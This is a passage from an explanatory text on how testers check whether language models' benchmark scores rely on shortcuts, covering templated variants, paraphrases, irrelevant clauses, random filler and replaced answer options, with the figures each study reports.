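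They then tried to undo the failure in 60 flipped pairs per model. While the model processed the variant, they replaced its internal values at the changed words, one layer at a time, with the values from the original question. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 pairs for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. A change at a single layer can therefore usually reverse the failure in Llama, whereas in the other two models the effect seems to spread across many layers. Even for Llama, the best attempt at a general repair recovered only 12.2% of failures.

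These experiments show where a model is sensitive to the change, but not why. If Llama had memorised an original question, putting back the internal values it computed for that question could restore the memorised answer just as well as it could restore correct reasoning.

### Finance

*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 58 financial topics, with five templates per topic and ten variants per template, for a total of 2,900 questions. In one template, the question is how much tax a company actually paid in a year. If its tax expense is $50,000 and the tax it still owes rises from $9,000 to $10,500, it paid $50,000 − $1,500 = $48,500.

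A language model helped draft the templates, and finance experts reviewed all 290. They found and corrected errors in 29 templates, which would otherwise have produced 290 faulty test questions. Only one expert reviewed each template outside a pilot set of 20, so some errors may remain.

Financial answers are rarely whole numbers, so the tester has to decide how much error to accept. Xie and colleagues accept anything within 5% of the correct answer. Some allowance is necessary, since one of their templates rounds a monthly interest rate of 0.4167% to 0.42%, which inflates the interest by almost 1% over seven years. But a 5% margin can also accept answers produced by a shortcut. In the tax question above, a model that repeats the $50,000 expense is only 3.1% off and is marked correct. Mondorf and colleagues, who reuse the FinChain templates, narrow the margin to 1%. A constraint would also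 help if it required the tax still owed to change enough that copying the first figure always fails.

GPT-4.1 had the highest share of correct final answers among the models of 2025, at 84.7%, while five small models trained for finance scored between 25% and 53%. Xie and colleagues wrote the templates from scratch, so these scores can't be compared with scores on well-known originals. The scores show how well models solve new problems, but a low score could be due to missing knowledge as easily as to a shortcut. The questions also follow US conventions, so *RusFinChain* (2026) had to adapt the method to Russian terms and rules.

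### Engineering

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, put more effort into checking their templates. Engineers wrote 150 templates by hand, and a program tested each one on 500 random draws. Three language models then reviewed the templates and, after revisions, passed 147. Three human experts per branch of engineering reviewed the same templates, and in the first round a majority rejected 15 of the 147 that the models had passed. To check the experts' attention, the researchers planted four faulty templates in each branch, and every expert caught all four. The experts unanimously approved all 150 templates after six rounds.

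With 15 variants per template, Gull and colleagues could measure how consistently a model solves the same kind of problem. The table shows four of the eleven models they tested, all from 2025 or 2026. The last column shows the share of templates a model would solve in all 15 variants if its errors fell at random. This share is approximate because the accuracy score includes some half marks.

| Model | Accuracy | Templates solved in all 15 variants | Expected if errors were random |
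|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 4% |

GPT-5.4 mini is only about two points less accurate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it solves every variant of far fewer templates. All four models solve every variant of more templates than they would if their errors were random, which means that their mistakes cluster in certain templates. Yet no model failed every variant of more than five templates, so each could usually solve at least one variant.

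Shortcuts probably don't cause most of this inconsistency, even though it looks like their effect. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and found that calculation errors were the most common fault for each model. Conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula, were less common, particularly on easy problems.

In engineering templates, unlike in the shrimp question, changing a value can change the solution method, for instance by moving a flow from one physical regime into another. Gull and colleagues allow this on purpose, for variety. Mondorf and colleagues wanted every variant to need the same reasoning, so they split such templates in two. Splitting is better for detecting shortcuts, because the tester can then compare variants that stay on one side of the threshold where the method changes with variants that cross it.

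### Searching for the hardest variants

A random sample may miss the few variants on which a model fails, so Mondorf and colleagues search for them with a method they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS).

The search needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answer alone. Mondorf and colleagues average the model's internal values over its whole response, then measure how far this average is from the averages for 200 correct responses to other variants of the same template. A large distance suggests that the model isn't solving the problem in its usual way. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong response had a larger distance than a right one 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset.

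The program starts from one variant, changes one slot at a time, and quickly estimates which new variants look unusual. It runs the model on 16 of them, some chosen at random, and measures the distance for each. It keeps the 16 variants with the largest distances so far and repeats the process for 15 rounds.

On GSM-Symbolic templates, the search produced much larger drops from the original GSM8K questions than random sampling did. Llama-3.2-3B lost 17.6 points under the search and 9.7 under random sampling, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost 9.0 and 2.2. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, losing 2.3 points under the search. Mondorf and colleagues report similar trends with templates from FinChain and EngTrace.

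The larger figures are close to a worst case, like Jia and Liang's choice of the most damaging of several added sentences. They don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, so a tester should report the random-sample result beside them. The search may also favour variants with awkward arithmetic, which would be harder for any solver. Testing several other models on the variants found with one model would show which failures are specific to that model.

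Mondorf and colleagues also used the search results for training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had answered wrongly and tested it on templates it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% when the training variants came from the easiest third, and to 83.0% when they came from the hardest third. Because the test templates were new, the model can't simply have memorised their solutions. But the test used only 15 of the 100 templates, and all were school maths problems of the same style, so the model may have learned habits that work only on such problems.

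## Rewording questions and adding irrelevant facts

A template changes names and numbers but repeats the sentences around them, so a model that depends on a familiar phrase can still answer every variant correctly. To test for that dependence, the tester rewords the question and keeps the facts the same. The tester can also keep the original wording and add an irrelevant clause. Both are meant to be answer-preserving changes, but if the new wording changes the meaning or the added fact turns out to matter, a careful reader would change the answer too.

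### Writing a paraphrase

There are two basic ways to reword a question. Word substitution replaces words with synonyms, so "35 days late" becomes "35 days overdue". Syntactic change keeps most of the words and rearranges the sentence. "The landlord can end the agreement if the rent is more than 30 days late" becomes "If the rent is more than 30 days late, the landlord can end the agreement."

Before rewording a question, the tester should list the words that have to stay, because many ordinary-looking words in law and medicine have a technical meaning. "More than 30 days" can't become "at least 30 days", because the two differ on day 30, and "can end" can't become "must end". In a clinical question, "shock" means a dangerous failure of the circulation, but a rewording program might change it to "fright".

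Rearranging a sentence is usually safer, but it can also change the meaning. "Every tenant signed a form" allows each tenant a separate form, while "A form was signed by every tenant" suggests that they all signed the same one. Moving the word "only" can also change what a sentence means.

A language model can check paraphrases in bulk. The tester asks it whether the original and the paraphrase each follow from the other. If only one does, the rewriting has added or lost information. The model that wrote the paraphrase should not check it, since it may repeat its own mistake.

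As with any variant, domain experts should then check whether the answer has changed. If there are too many paraphrases to check, they can take a random sample and report the share in which it has.

### Synonyms and sentence structure compared

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the two kinds of rewording separately on 23 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used the benchmarks SQuAD, MMLU and AMEGA. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases written by physicians. A language model scores each AMEGA answer against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

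Llama-3.3-70B wrote the synonym versions. It had to replace words while preserving the meaning and any specialist terms. In SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage untouched. For the syntactic versions, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, such as its subject and object. Rules then determined which of eight changes were possible. The change from active to passive, for example, needs a direct object and a main verb other than "have". The program picked one of the possible changes at random, and Llama rewrote the sentence.

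| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new sentence structure | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The last two columns give Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that appear in the same order in both. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so 0.98 means about three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means about 16 did. With synonyms, GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD. With new sentence structure, gpt-oss-120b rose from 14th to 9th.

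Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. Their evidence is limited, because several models score within a point of each other on AMEGA, so small chance differences can reorder them. On MMLU, where the scores dropped most, the ranking hardly changed.

They also conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. That would explain the large drop on MMLU, but so would faulty paraphrases. In one of their examples, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might well hesitate over these options,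 so a model that answers wrongly has not necessarily used a shortcut.

Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites, so it is unclear how common such cases are. The scores suggest they could be common. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, although they differ widely in size and come from several companies. Either damage to roughly a tenth of the questions or a shared dependence on standard wording would produce this pattern, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. On SQuAD, where the rewriting left the correct answer unchanged, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than new sentence structure did.

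Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. This does not show that small models are more robust, because the smallest scored 13.3% and had few correct answers to lose. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a test of rewording in maths problems, avoids this problem by counting a model as robust only if its original accuracy is also high.

### GSM-IC: one irrelevant sentence

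Jia and Liang's added sentences resembled the question but described someone or something else. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the method to school maths in a test called GSM-IC. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, and the solver has to find Jessica's present age, which is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. This implies that he became a father at 14, but it doesn't affect Jessica's age.

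Shi and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and varied three features:

- Topic: the sentence either fits the story or concerns something else, such as a shoe size.
- Names: it mentions either someone connected to a character, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", or a stranger.
- Numbers: its number is either within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

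Combining these features gave 58,052 questions. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution, then ran the models on a sample of 4,000 questions.

The models were OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5, both long out of date. With a chain of thought, Codex solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when they were unrelated (80.7%). It was also lower when the names in them were connected to the characters (68.3%) than when they were not (76.6%). The size of the number had less effect.

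Only six of the 100 problems were answered correctly with every added sentence in the sample. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because each problem appeared with about 40 different sentences and, as with large contrast sets, a single wrong answer counts as failure. The drop of 22.6 points in average accuracy is a better measure, though it may be slightly too large. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods could solve, so a few of the original answers may have been correct by luck.

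The wrong answers show two kinds of distraction. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so the correct answer for her yearly spending on soap is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used the ten months in its calculation. With a chain of thought, it used none of the new numbers but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and answered $96. A tester who looks only for the irrelevant number in the model's working would miss the second kind of error.

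Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. The model could therefore often find the right answer despite the irrelevant sentence, but didn't do so reliably.

### GSM-NoOp: clauses that look relevant

According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), the GSM-Plus benchmark added sentences on the same topic as the problem, and performance fell even for larger models. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp by modifying the GSM-Symbolic templates to include statements that seem relevant to the calculation itself.

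In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

| Model (2024) | Standard variants | With an irrelevant clause | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
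| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The often-quoted drop of 65 points is for Phi-3-mini, measured from its score of 83.7 on the full GSM8K test. Mirzadeh and colleagues also replaced the worked examples in the prompt with eight solved variants of the same problem, none of which had the extra clause. This made little difference to several models, although some weaker ones did much better. The researchers conclude that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

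The kiwi error supports that conclusion, but some of the other added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Donating the items doesn't change what they cost, so the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, and some human readers would probably leave those items out too.

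In another problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The given prices are current, so the correct answer is $291. The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is wrong, but the word "assuming" again suggests that the 10% figure should be used.

### The 2026 re-run

All those scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier. A 2026 re-run retested the version of GPT-4o available when GSM-NoOp appeared and added Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 1,000 questions, ten from each of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, and the same style of prompt with eight worked examples.

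Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters made new clauses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the three published examples as a guide and asked it for one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement per question. This produced 945 usable clauses. The re-run with all of them included closely reproduced the original drop.

Two models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, then labelled every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On the questions containing those 117 clauses, each tested model scored 0 to 2 points lower than it did without an added clause, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experimenters conclude that the tested models had reasonably assumed the extra information was there for a purpose.

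The filter passed the clause "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" in a question about a later month. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" because a reader might use either price. It also correctly rejected a clause saying that three of a player's baskets had been worth two points, not three, since this could change his total. The first two clauses are harder to tell apart because each gives a fact about an earlier month that a careful reader would probably ignore.

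This inconsistency fits the poor agreement between the two auditing models. One accepted 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. Their kappa was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the choice of auditor. But such low agreement means the test had no settled definition of "truly irrelevant".

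The filter could also have produced the result by hiding a weakness that language models share. If they tend to treat every number as something to calculate with, an auditing model would label the most misleading clauses ambiguous, and the filter would remove the questions that reveal the weakness. GPT-5.5 comes from a different company than Claude, but they could still share the weakness, and GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. The experimenters point out that the models' errors closely track the ambiguity labels, but either genuine ambiguity or a shared weakness would cause this.

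Only 117 questions remained, so each is worth almost a percentage point. The test could easily miss a real drop of three or four points, but it is very unlikely to miss one as large as GPT-4o's original 32-point drop. The re-run gives good evidence that clearly irrelevant clauses no longer cause a large drop in these models, and that faulty clauses can create the appearance of one. It can't establish how much of the 2024 result came from faulty clauses, because the original clauses remain unavailable. Ambiguity doesn't explain the kiwi error, since the question asks for the number of kiwis whatever their size.

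### Establishing that a clause is irrelevant

The dispute could have been much smaller if either test had included evidence of how people read the clauses. A clause is irrelevant if a careful human reader who has the knowledge the question requires would give the same answer with or without the clause. A tester can establish this in five steps before running any model.

1. Write down why the clause can't affect the answer. "The question asks for a count, and size doesn't change a count" is a reason. "It's just extra detail" is not.
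2. Give the complete question to at least two qualified readers who don't know that anyone has added a sentence, and have them answer it. Give the original to other readers for comparison.
3. Show the readers the clause and ask whether any reasonable interpretation would make it matter.
4. Keep the clause if the readers give the original answer and find no such interpretation. Put disputed clauses in a separate set.
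5. Report the models' scores on both sets, along with the number of clauses in each.

The second step comes before the third because a direct question about relevance makes readers more alert, and they might then correctly dismiss a clause that would have misled them during an ordinary reading.

Qualified readers matter more in law and medicine than in school maths. Suppose the added sentence in the lease question is "The landlord accepted late rent from Anna Reed twice last year." Most people would read this as background, but a lawyer may ask whether the landlord has given up the right to insist on prompt payment. "The flat has two balconies" is safer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used three language models to flag ambiguous questions in advanced benchmarks, because they argued that ordinary annotators lack the knowledge to judge them. That is a good reason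 to find experts, but the re-run shows that models are a doubtful substitute.

Another approach is to generate questions in which the added facts are irrelevant by construction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate maths problems from a graph of the quantities involved and add distracting material to the graph in a controlled way. An added quantity is mathematically irrelevant if no chain of calculation leads from it to the answer, but a person still has to check that the English wording doesn't suggest otherwise. The added material still affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

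Like other answer-preserving changes, each irrelevant clause should have an answer-changing counterpart. The answer doesn't change if five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller, but it becomes 185 if Oliver gives five away. The counterpart also helps interpret errors, because a model that answers 185 in both cases has treated the smaller kiwis as if they had been given away.

### Stable totals and unstable answers

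Small average drops, like those in the re-run, don't show whether individual answers stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues examined this by putting about 10,000 tokens of random-letter words, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", before each question. Unlike an added clause, this filler is outside the question and has no meaning.

The experiment tested eight models on samples from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA have difficult multiple-choice questions, while Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA have open-ended questions. Each model answered each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, using each of ten filler texts twice. The models ran with reasoning switched off, or at the lowest setting if they couldn't run without it.

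For each question i, the change is

Δᵢ = share of correct answers with filler − share of correct answers without it

The change in total accuracy is the average of Δᵢ over all questions, so gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also average the absolute values |Δᵢ|, which don't cancel, and call the result instability. Suppose five of 100 questions go from always right to always wrong, and another five do the opposite. Accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 10%.

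Two sets of 20 answers will differ a little by chance even if the filler has no effect. To estimate this difference, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets from the answers without filler and measured the gap. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.7% and the chance level was 2.1%, so the corrected figure is 4.6%. The table gives corrected figures for four models on that benchmark.

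| Model | Accuracy without filler | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's total score barely changed, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 21 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Selecting the worst-affected questions exaggerates the drop, because some are selected by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, using half the answers to select the questions and the other half to measure the loss. Grok still lost 26.3 points and GPT-5.4 lost 29.0.

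Total accuracy was usually stable, but not always. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA.

Some of the flips are on trivial questions. One asks for 22 / 2 + 9, with ten options. Without filler, GPT-5.4 first wrote "19", then worked out 20 and corrected itself. With filler, it again began with 19, but miscalculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept the wrong answer. Another answer went from wrong to right with filler, on a question asking for the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 wrongly included overheads and answered $23 without filler, but gave the correct $13 with it.

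These flips are unlikely to reveal a shortcut in the questions. A cue in a question should mislead several models in similar ways, but the changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Chance doesn't explain this, because the changes had an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the same model's answers. Each model has its own set of unstable questions. Filler was more likely to affect questions on which a model was uncertain, but that uncertainty did not predict whether the filler would help or hurt.

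More reasoning made the answers more stable. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%, and its loss on the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 points to 6.4. Even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced both figures for GPT-5.4, though its performance on some questions still got much worse.

Tests with irrelevant clauses need a control. Even ten tokens of made-up words caused measurable instability, so some answers will change whatever text is added. The tester should run each question several times with the clause, several times with meaningless text of the same length in the same place, and several times with no addition. If the clause changes more answers than the meaningless text does, only the excess is evidence that the clause's content misled the model.

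## Changing the answer options and hiding parts of the question

The answer options in a multiple-choice question can help a model find the right answer without using the question. The model may recognise the correct option from training, prefer it because it is the longest, or infer it from similarities among the options. Testers look for these shortcuts by editing the options while keeping the question the same, and by hiding part of the question to see how much the score drops.

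### Replacing the correct option

The none-of-the-others substitution replaces the text of the correct option with "None of the other answers". Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed it in *None of the Others* as an automatic test for multiple-choice questions in any subject. In the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man, "None of the other answers" would replace "chlamydia", and the other options would remain lupus, tuberculosis, and the bacterium that causes syphilis. Those three should still be wrong, so the new option is correct.

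A model that has memorised the link between this question and "chlamydia" can no longer find that word among the options. The replacement has no connection with urine tests or sexual history, so the model can't select it by association either. Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the model has to reject each of the other options, which takes some understanding of the subject. But a model that has memorised "chlamydia" could still answer correctly by checking the list for that word and choosing "none" when it is missing.

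Sánchez Salido and colleagues applied it to 13,346 questions from MMLU and to 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a set of university-entry questions that has never been public. The table shows accuracy on the English versions for six of the models they tested.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, "none" correct | Private set, original | Private set, "none" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
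| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% of it on the private set. Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the smaller loss on the private set as a sign of contamination in MMLU. It may be, although the two sets also differ in subject and level. The 50% loss is more important, because the models can't have memorised questions that were never public. Memory of particular test questions therefore explains at most a small part of the loss.

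They also report that models lose more accuracy on questions in the original language than on translations, which the models are less likely to have seen. Their MMLU results don't support this. Of the 16 models in the results table, half lost a larger share of their accuracy in the original English and half lost a larger share in Spanish.

GPT-3.5 scored 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding "none". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that this option is usually wrong. That habit is also a shortcut, but it relies on a pattern in how people write exams, and it lowers the score even when a model has never seen the question.

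### The substitution on MedQA

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician then checked whether "None of the other answers" was correct for each question and confirmed it for 68. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing a chain of thought before each answer.

| Model | Originals correct (of 68) | Variants correct (of 68) | Drop |
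|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

These counts come from the article's table, where the drops match the scores. The text gives different drops for three models: 23 for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o. Confidence intervals made by resampling 68 questions should normally have bounds that are multiples of 1/68, but the printed bounds are all multiples of 1/74 (2.70%, for instance, is 2/74). They may come from an earlier version of the test with 74 questions. Whether the smallest drop is statistically significant depends on how many answers flipped in each direction, which the totals don't show.

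Bedi and colleagues reason that both versions pose the same clinical problem, so a model that works through it should score the same on each, and a drop suggests pattern matching. Scores dropped least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. That fits the pattern-matching explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that longer reasoning helps offset a bias against choosing "none". No doctors answered both versions, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from the format.

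### People find the format harder too

Educational researchers had measured this effect in students. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score was 0.614 on ordinary questions and 0.418 when "none of the above" was the correct answer. This drop of about a third does not show that the students had memorised the exam.

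Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions with the correct option replaced and reported drops of 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Both lost roughly the same share of their score as the students did. In the MedQA test, DeepSeek-R1 lost only a tenth of its correct answers, while Llama-3.3-70B lost almost half. The comparison with students is rough because they and the models answered different questions, but it gives some idea of how large a drop the format alone might cause.

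As a control, Tam and colleagues replaced a wrong option with "none of the above". Scores stayed close to the originals, so the phrase's presence alone does little to lower them. But this control doesn't rule out a tendency for models to avoid "none of the above", because that tendency wouldn't lower scores when the option is wrong.

Their test of different phrasings for the replacement option is more revealing. GPT-4o mini scored 37.6% when "Answer not found" replaced the correct option and 49.4% when "None options are correct" replaced it. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 13.4% with "Answer not found" and 32.3% with "None of the above". Every phrasing removes the same correct option, so the differences must come from how the models treat the replacement. A tester who tries only one phrasing could misjudge the size of the effect by more than ten percentage points.

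Tam and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on questions in this format. With the more effective of two training methods, its accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The model had gained hardly any knowledge, so much of its original failure must have come from habit. But its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none" was a wrong option, so part of what it had learned was to choose "none" more often.

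### When the next-best option is defensible

The substitution requires the other options to be wrong, but in many exam questions they are only worse than the correct one. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and one of the other options is "an embryo", the stage just before. Without "a fetus" among the options, a reasonable person might choose "an embryo" because it is close enough.

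Medical exams often ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *most appropriate* treatment, and these questions still have an answer when the best option is removed. Suppose doctors normally treat an infection with one drug and keep a second for patients who are allergic to the first. If the tester removes the first drug from the options, the second is the most appropriate treatment left on the list, and a doctor might well prefer it to giving no treatment. The tester can reduce the problem by rewording the question to ask for *the* recommended first treatment, but then both the original and the variant need the new wording.

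Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by requiring each question to have a single exact answer and rejecting options that form a sequence, such as stages of development. They used GPT-4o to apply these rules, and it classified an average of 73% of the questions in science and technical subjects as suitable, compared with about 50% in the social sciences. On a sample of 200 questions, people agreed with GPT-4o's classifications only 72.4% of the time. (The paper also gives a kappa of 0.82, but kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The test therefore still contains an unknown number of doubtful questions.

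The drop in accuracy also varied by subject in a way that fits this concern. It was 66% in business ethics and 61% in human ageing, but only 18% in college mathematics. Tam and colleagues point out that a solver can calculate a mathematical answer first and then see that it isn't listed, whereas a business ethics question requires comparing the options. The second-best course of action in an ethical dilemma may also be hard to fault, unlike a wrong number.

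In the MedQA test, 32 of the 100 altered questions failed the clinician's check. This share is a rough estimate because it comes from one clinician and 100 questions. If the same share of all 1,273 MedQA test questions failed, automatic substitution would produce about 400 questions with a doubtful answer key. A drop of 20 or 30 points in an unchecked test could then be largely due to errors in the key.

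### What a model gains from seeing the options

Taking the options away altogether avoids the problems of "none". Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models' answers with and without options on 15 benchmarks. Some gain is inevitable, because a model that can't work out the answer can still guess. They therefore calculate how far the gain exceeds what guessing would produce. In a slightly rearranged form, their measure is

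E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

where A_options is accuracy with the options, A_free is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. A model that answers 60% of questions without options and guesses blindly among four on the rest would score 60 + 10 = 70%. If it scores 82%, E is 12 points.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models saw the options only after reasoning about the question. However, large models that could reason while seeing the options did significantly better than in free text. Picking the option closest to their free-text answer would not have produced the whole gain. More difficult wrong options did not reliably reduce the gain, and for some models they increased it.

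Raman and colleagues interpret this gain as the model exploiting the options, but some of it may be legitimate. The options show what precision or units the examiner wants, and a model may use medical knowledge to rule out three diagnoses. Free-text grading can also widen the gap, because a grading program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. To limit this, the researchers kept only questions whose correct answers their program could recognise.

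They also used a more careful version of the "none" substitution. In a four-option benchmark, "none" replaces the correct option in a quarter of the questions and a wrong option in the rest, so it is right as often as any other option. A model therefore gains nothing by always avoiding or always choosing it. The tester can also compare how often the model chooses "none" with how often it should. This change reduced the advantage of reasoning models over other models.

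### The order and length of options

Shuffling the options is the simplest change, since it can't affect which one is correct. It detects a preference for a position, such as C, and breaks a memorised link between a question and a letter. The tester should shuffle each question's options several times and compare the results with repeated runs in the original order, because some answers change between runs anyway.

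The shuffling test in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison is necessary. The researchers reordered the options in 175 medical questions that need an image. Without the image, GPT-5's score dropped by ten questions, from 37.7% to 32.0%, and the other models also lost accuracy. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on the position of the options. With the image, GPT-5's score rose by eight questions, from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they attribute partly to chance. The two changes are too similar in size to treat one as noise and the other as evidence of a shortcut. The drop across all the models without the image is better evidence, although they may all have been tested on the same unlucky ordering.

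The length of an option had a much larger effect in *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o lengthened either the correct option or one wrong option in MMLU questions, using text that in principle should not help in choosing an answer. For the capital of France, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The tested models answered without a chain of thought.

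| Model | Original | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The paper's abstract says the smallest model's score fell from 89 to 36, but both figures are for altered versions of the questions. Compared with its score on the original questions, the model lost 24 points when a wrong option was lengthened. GPT-4o, the strongest model, lost only 1.9 points, so its preference for long options was much weaker.

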